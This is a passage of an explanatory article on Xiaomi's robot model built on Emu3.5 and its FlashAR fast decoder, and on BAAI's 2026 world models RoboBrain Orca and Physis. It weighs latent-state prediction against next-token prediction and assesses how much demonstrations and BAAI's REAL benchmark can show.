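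The robot training weakened Xiaomi's model at image generation and editing. The model scored 0.74 on GenEval and 4.08 on ImgEdit, both below BAAI's figures for Emu3.5. Counting objects was its weakest skill, at 0.49. Xiaomi describes the general abilities as well preserved, but it compares the model with Qwen-Image in its table and leaves out Emu3.5.

### A faster decoder without DiDA

Xiaomi also released something that BAAI had promised but not delivered, a fast version with public weights. It adapted FlashAR, the decoder that Zhou and colleagues had developed for Emu3.5. The usual method predicts each token from left to right. FlashAR adds a second output that predicts the token below, and combines the two predictions for each position:

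z = g × z_across + (1 − g) × z_down

Each z holds the scores of all possible tokens, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns to set. The model can predict a token once the tokens to its left and above it are known, so it can generate a whole diagonal of the image at once. A grid of 64 by 64 tokens has 127 diagonals, so an image takes 127 steps instead of 4,096. Unlike DiDA, this method never revises a token after generating it.

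On a single H20 chip, the ordinary method took 451 seconds for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, close to BAAI's 512 seconds. The new decoder took 16.6 seconds, about 27 times as fast. With vLLM, the time fell to 5.44 seconds per image, which Xiaomi advertises as 83 times as fast. The 5.44 seconds is an average over a batch of up to 28 sequences. In a full batch, a person would wait about 76 seconds for an image if each image needs two sequences for classifier-free guidance, or 152 seconds if it needs one. The 27-fold gain is therefore a better guide for a single user, though the 5.44-second average is more useful to a company that needs thousands of images.

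Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* (2026) lists the fast weights among its July 2026 releases. In September the company added a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, along with weights for the subtask and video tasks. It also announced its training code, but the page's training section still lists the code as coming later.

### Models that search for information or act

*ToolArtist* (2026) describes another model built on Emu3.5, for image requests that depend on information the model may not have. The model uses tools to find relevant text and pictures, then generates the image in the same sequence. It can do this without passing the work to another model because Emu3.5 reads and produces both text and image tokens.

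Several robot models follow the older Emu3 and, unlike Emu3.5, output movements. UniVLA, from 2025, represents text, images and actions as tokens in one sequence and probably grew out of Emu3. According to *World Model for Robot Learning*, UniVLA first trains on large amounts of video to learn how events cause one another, so it needs no separate world model. *UniviewVLA* (2026) extends the approach by predicting what the scene would look like from additional camera angles. Generating these views in full would make the robot too slow, so when it acts, the model predicts only a few tokens describing the motion, then the action.

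*Unified Diffusion VLA* (2025) starts from a model trained by next-token prediction, probably Emu3 again, and converts it to discrete diffusion. The model then refines a picture of the future and the robot's next action together over several steps, so the picture can influence the action before either is final. BAAI made much the same conversion with DiDA, but only for images.

Reka, an AI company with no apparent connection to BAAI, independently reached a similar overall design. Its *Rho-1*, a research preview from October 2026, has 19 billion parameters and keeps text, images, video and robot actions in one sequence. It predicts text one token at a time but produces images and video by diffusion, in eight passes.

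## BAAI's 2026 models that predict the next state of the world

Emu3.5 predicts the next token of a text or a picture. The two models that BAAI announced in June 2026, RoboBrain Orca and Physis-v0.1, are meant to predict the next state of a scene, such as where each object is and whether it is about to fall. They hold this state in a latent representation, an internal numerical summary, and turn it into words, pictures or robot movements as the task requires.

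### Why BAAI moved on from Emu

Wang Zhongyuan describes a path from language models to multimodal models, then to world models, and then to "physical AGI", meaning general intelligence that can work in the real world. Emu3 and Emu3.5 were the multimodal step. 董 reports that at a press briefing in June, Wang showed a slide of this path that BAAI had drawn in 2024.

Wang told 界面新闻 that BAAI could not have skipped this step, because it first needed practice with multimodal models and had to discover that they follow a scaling law. The need for practice is easy to believe, but the scaling law is a weaker reason because BAAI published only one training run for Emu3.5.

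By early 2026, BAAI considered the multimodal approach largely worked out. It left further development to companies and formally started a project to build a foundation model of the world. The main motive was robotics, where Wang says today's models passively carry out one kind of task in one kind of place. 北京日报's *“北京队”推动AI迈向“物理觉醒”* (2026) gives an example of what they lack. While a child sleeps and someone noisily washes dishes in the kitchen, the father waves a hand, and the mother understands at once and closes the bedroom door. To do the same without spoken instructions, a robot would have to combine the noise, the sleeping child and the gesture.

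### Four routes and a fifth

Wang objects to each of the four existing kinds of world model.

| What the model centres on | Wang's objection |
|---|---|
| Language | It learns the world as text describes it and does not understand physical consequences. |
| Pixels | It learns how things look, partly from films, so objects may vanish or defy gravity. |
| Three-dimensional structure | It can rebuild a space, but shapes do not reveal the physical state of things. |
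| Visual representations | It predicts how a summary of an image changes, which is different from how physical laws make the world change. |

Wang is firmest about video generators, which he says are not world models. In the interview by 邱, he traced the habit of calling them that to OpenAI, which described Sora as a "world simulator", a term he finds fairly accurate.

Wang's example of the flying pigs is not a strong argument, because people can also imagine flying pigs and still know that a real pig will stay on the ground. A better test is to start a video generator from an ordinary scene, ask for nothing impossible, and see what it predicts. His example of a clock is closer to this test. If the camera turns away from a clock and returns 20 seconds later, the clock should show that 20 seconds have passed, and he says mainstream video generators do not reliably get this right.

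BAAI's fifth route combines the first and the fourth. It compresses every kind of input into one latent space, and separate decoders produce language, images or actions from it. Wang agrees with LeCun that language models have serious limits, but he wants to keep language because it carries most of what people have learned about the physical world.

The objection to the fourth route also applies to the fifth. Calling a latent representation a physical state does not make it follow physical laws. BAAI's best answer is that its models receive more information than a camera provides. A full cup and an empty one may look the same from the side, but a force sensor in a robot's gripper can distinguish them.

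In 钛媒体's *智源王仲远：世界模型是通往物理AGI之桥*, Wang said that BAAI had not yet fully worked out the fifth route and so would not define it as a category. He told 界面新闻 that the bet on latent space might be right or wrong, and that the results would show which within two years.

### Two ways to predict a falling glass

Suppose a robot pushes a full glass off a table, and a model has to predict the scene a few seconds later.

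A model like Emu3.5 predicts a picture of the floor. At 512 by 512 pixels the picture has 1,024 tokens, and many of them depend on where each splinter lands, which nobody could know in advance. Say that splinters and water cover 200 patches, and that about 1,000 different tokens are equally likely for each. Even a perfect model would then have a loss of at least

200 × ln 1,000 ≈ 1,380

on those patches. Now compare a model that knows the glass will break with one that considers breaking and surviving equally likely. The second model's ignorance adds only ln 2, or about 0.7. What matters most to a robot makes up about one two-thousandth of the loss.

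A latent model tries to avoid this. An encoder E turns the current camera image oₜ into a state sₜ, and a predictor F estimates the next state from sₜ and the action aₜ:

sₜ = E(oₜ) and ŝₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ)

A simple way to train it is to compare the predicted state with the encoded version of what really happened:

L = ‖F(sₜ, aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖²

This is a textbook form, and Orca and Physis may use a different one. If the encoder has learned to discard the position of each splinter, the predictor only has to predict whether the glass is whole and where the water is going. A robot can also predict the results of several actions in this space and compare them without generating any images. The same comparison would take minutes with Emu3.5, because its plans consist of finished keyframes.

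In the simple form of latent prediction above, the encoder could give every scene the same state, which would bring the loss to zero and teach the model nothing. Designers have to prevent this. Emu3.5 does not have the problem because its tokenizer is fixed before the transformer starts to learn.

Uncertain outcomes are also harder to represent. If a plastic cup is equally likely to land upright or on its side, the loss above is lowest when the model predicts the average of the two states, which may match neither. A token model can instead give each outcome a probability of one half.

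The encoder may also discard information that matters. Wang often gives the example of a bottle about to fall, where the outcome depends on whether the cap is on. The cap takes up little of the image, but if the encoder discarded it as a detail, the model couldn't reliably predict whether the bottle would spill. Anyone can check for the cap in a predicted image, but a latent state has to be decoded first, and the decoder can also make mistakes.

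The calculation about splinters therefore gives BAAI a good reason to try latent states, but it does not show that they work better. Small gains add up over trillions of tokens, and language models have learned many facts from a loss that mostly reflects word choice.

### How RoboBrain Orca learns

BAAI trained Orca on 125,000 hours of video and 160 million event annotations, according to 钟. The training has two parts, which BAAI calls unconscious and conscious learning.

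In unconscious learning, Orca learns how the world changes from ordinary video alone. It might learn that a rolling ball slows down or that poured water spreads. In conscious learning, it learns from descriptions of events, instructions for tasks, and questions with answers. These pick out changes that are meaningful to people, such as a door closing. Such changes are rare in raw video, where most frames look almost the same as the one before.

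If all the annotations belong to the 125,000 hours of video, there is one for every 2.8 seconds on average. Emu3.5's training data had similar spacing, with a keyframe every 3.7 seconds and speech or captions in between. Orca's collection is less than 2% of the roughly 6.9 million hours that BAAI gathered for Emu3.5, but it includes a lot of first-person footage of people handling things, which is closer to what a robot's camera records. BAAI has evidently accepted less video in exchange for more relevant footage and denser descriptions.

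Once Orca has learned to represent states, three kinds of decoder read them out:

- The text decoder answers questions about what is happening and what will change.
- The image decoder draws a predicted scene.
- The action decoder produces movements for a robot.

In the falling-glass example, one predicted state could lead to the sentence "the glass will break", a picture of splinters on the floor, or a gripper movement to catch the glass. 沈 describes this as thinking, seeing and moving at the same time. In principle, the three outputs should agree because they come from the same state. Emu3.5 can produce only the sentence and the picture.

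Orca's pre-training used no action labels. Its shared representation came from video and text, so the action decoder must have learned to control a robot's joints in later training. 钟 reports that the representation still helps robots cope with new situations. If this holds up, it would be valuable, because recordings of robots are much scarcer than video.

A model that has never seen motor commands in pre-training has learned what usually follows an event, or a described event, but may not have learned what happens when a gripper closes with slightly too little force. It would also have to learn that from the later robot data, and how much it does has to be tested experimentally.

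钟 writes that Orca's text decoder is "better" at understanding changes of state and reasoning about motion, and that its image decoder is better at showing how real scenes respond to interaction, but names no rival model and gives no scores. 钟 also writes that performance on later tasks can rise as the training data grows, again without figures. These claims are plausible, but readers can't tell from them how much better Orca is than the alternatives.

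The central idea would be fairly simple to test. Researchers could keep Orca's representation fixed, train an action decoder on a few hours of robot recordings, and measure how often the robot succeeds in rooms it has not seen. They would then repeat the test with the same decoder and recordings, replacing Orca's representation with the internal features of Emu3.5 or a JEPA model. The difference in success rates would show what next-state training contributed.

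BAAI says Orca can support robots that work on their own for long periods in warehouses and hotels. This is best read as a goal, because 雷峰网's *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026) described the model as still under development at the June announcement.

### What is known about Physis-v0.1

杨 (2026) reports in *世界模型是下一代人工智能的基座模型* that Physis has a physical-state encoder, which compresses video, depth images, 3D point clouds, and force and touch signals into a latent state of one standard form. Physis then predicts how this state will develop, and decoders turn the prediction into the output each use requires.

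BAAI intends Physis for industry, robotics, simulation and scientific research. CGTN also mentions digital twins, which are computer models that mirror a particular machine or factory. An engineer might use one to predict what will happen if a conveyor belt runs 10% faster, before changing the real one. Wang also mentions predicting how proteins change shape. That would be a large step from predicting how a cup falls, and BAAI has a separate model, OpenComplex, for proteins.

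BAAI calls Physis the world's first general world foundation model. Wang told 界面新闻 that the field had not agreed on what a general world foundation model is, and that direct comparison was therefore impossible. Without an agreed definition, the claim to be first is also hard to assess.

BAAI also states that Physis can reason over long periods in more than 50 complex physical scenes. This suggests some variety, but the claim would be more informative with an error rate for each scene and a list of scenes the model had not trained on.

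Getting data may be the hardest problem. Internet video doesn't record force or touch, so Physis needs sensor recordings, which are rare and expensive. Simulators can produce this kind of data cheaply, but Wang doubts that a model trained mainly on simulated data would understand the real world, because people wrote the simulator's rules and those rules are incomplete. He told Yang that BAAI was still experimenting with how much simulated data to use.

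Most coverage credits BAAI with making Physis, but 操 (2026), in *世界模型：AI通向物理现实的钥匙*, credits Inverse Matrix, a start-up that was four months old when the model appeared. Chen Boyuan, a 22-year-old researcher who co-founded the company, also leads BAAI's centre for world models, so the two accounts are probably compatible and Physis may be joint work.

### What a demonstration can prove

At the June briefing, Wang showed early results from Physis, which according to 董 included realistic refraction of light, long-term memory, and a clock that still showed the right time after going out of view and coming back. He called the model very early work, which is why its version number is 0.1.

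A demonstration of this kind shows that the model can get a case right at least once. In the clock example, the hands moved by the right amount while they were hidden. A model that only continues what it sees would have no basis for doing this, so unless the result was luck, the model must have kept track of the passing time somehow.

What it cannot show is how often the model succeeds. Suppose a model gets the clock right in one attempt out of ten, and its developers make 20 attempts and show the best. The chance that they will have at least one success to show is

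1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If a developer showed only successful outputs, an audience would see a perfect clock even from a model that usually fails. There is no sign that BAAI selected its results this way, but the demonstration would look the same if it had. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 5% of the time would take about 60 successes in a row on independent cases chosen before anyone saw the results.

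A correct picture may also have the wrong cause. Many videos show a straw that seems to bend in a glass of water, so a model can learn to draw the bend without learning the law behind it:

n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂

Here n₁ and n₂ describe how strongly each material slows light, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the light on either side of the surface. Light that enters water at 45 degrees continues at about 32 degrees, while in cooking oil it continues at about 29. A model that has learned the law should draw slightly different bends in the two liquids, while one that has only learned what straws look like will probably draw the same bend in both. In a system with decoders, the bend might come from the image decoder rather than the predicted state.

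The clock allows a similar check. A second hand moves 6 degrees a second, so after 37 seconds out of view it should have moved 222 degrees. The most revealing test would use a clock that had stopped before the camera turned away. It should show the same time when the camera returns, and a model that has only learned that clock hands move will get this wrong.

Wang's standard for a true world model requires much more than a demonstration. He told 界面新闻 that the competing approaches will start to converge once a system meets that standard. Physis-v0.1 did not meet it in the results he showed, and he did not claim that it had.

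### The November versions and BAAI's own tests

BAAI presented a newer version, Physis-V1-Preview, on 24 November 2026, according to 周 (2026) in *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布*. 网易智能 (2026) spells the name Physis-v1.0-preview in *智源推出REAL物理AI开放创新平台*. BAAI now describes it as a foundation model for "physical AI". BAAI also announced Innata-0, a "native embodied world system", and released HumanCOIN, a first-person dataset that links what people observe, intend and do. Recording intentions is useful because ordinary video rarely shows what a person was trying to achieve, which makes failed attempts hard to identify.

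The same event introduced REAL, a system for testing physical AI that covers 158 indicators in settings from purely digital tests to real workplaces. 操 reports that BAAI had surveyed 102 public benchmarks and found them fragmented and remote from practice, with some benchmark builders both judging and competing. According to 东方财富网's *智源推出REAL平台，构建物理AI真实智能“标尺”* (2026), single demonstrations and rankings can no longer measure how well a system copes with complex real settings. That limitation also applies to Physis's refraction and clock results.

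BAAI's first ranking of world models covered 16 systems and 1,113 test questions. Kling 4.0, a closed video generator, came first with 53.32 points. Closed models averaged 48.7 points and open ones 30.3. BAAI found that the models were still weak at spatial reasoning, physical laws, and cause and effect. These findings are better evidence for Wang's criticism of video generators than the flying pigs are.

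The ranking mainly covers video generators, so it does not show that predicting latent states works better. This focus is a slightly odd choice for BAAI, because Wang had complained in June that existing tests focused on video generation and missed what matters in a foundation model (北京商报, *物理AI有了新考场*, 2026). BAAI also now both evaluates models and builds its own, so a test of Physis by another group would carry more weight than one under REAL.

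Chen compares physical AI to a 100-kilometre race that has only just started. He says many models can complete tasks in a prepared laboratory but are still far from ready for real industrial sites.

### Do these models continue the Emu approach?

BAAI presents the 2026 models as the next step after Emu. Wang told 钛媒体 that the models keep Emu3.5's training approach of compressing text, images and video into one space and training on all of them together from the start. BAAI had also described Emu3.5 as predicting the next state, and part of the new team came from BAAI's multimodal group. 钛媒体 writes that Physis turns its inputs into "physical state tokens", which sounds similar to Emu's approach.

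There is also good evidence for a break. The table compares the three models as BAAI and the press describe them.

| | Emu3.5 | RoboBrain Orca | Physis-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns to predict | The next text or visual token | The next state in a latent space | The next physical state in a latent space |
| Main inputs | Text, images and video keyframes | Text, images and video | Video, depth, point clouds, force and touch |
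| Source of the output | The predicted tokens themselves | Separate text, image and action decoders | Decoders for different uses |

The most important difference between Emu3.5 and Orca is how their predictions become output. Emu3.5 predicts its output directly, apart from a final conversion into pixels. Orca first predicts a state that is neither text nor image, which other components then have to turn into output. Emu3 was meant to show that one model could work without such specialized components. 杨 reports that Physis predicts latent states instead of pixels and frames, and 操 adds that its makers want it to predict which action leads to which state. Emu3.5 does this only through written instructions.

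BAAI's leaders have also changed their emphasis. In the interview that Geopolitechs published, Huang called the autoregressive approach the only universal path for every kind of data, and stressed that Emu3 used discrete codes for vision, language and action. A few months later, Wang described the move from predicting the next token to predicting the next physical state as a change of paradigm. Both statements can be true if Physis predicts states one after another, since that would still be autoregressive. But it would not be next-token prediction as BAAI tested it with Emu3.

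Researchers use "token" both for discrete symbols and for continuous lists of numbers that pass through a transformer, so the word alone does not show which kind the new states are. If they are continuous, BAAI has in one respect gone back to the embeddings of its first two Emu models.

BAAI could also have predicted states while keeping discrete tokens. *PhiZero*, a world model from another group, learns a "physical language" from ordinary videos, in which a short sequence of discrete codes stands for a change in the world. The model predicts these codes first, then renders the video. For the falling glass, a few codes might represent the fall and the break, and the renderer would fill in the splinters. This applies Emu's method to events instead of image patches.

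Wang told 董 that the new work is both a continuation and a new extension. That seems about right for its aims, the people involved and the team's belief in training on everything together. The method departs more clearly from the earlier work, at least for Orca.
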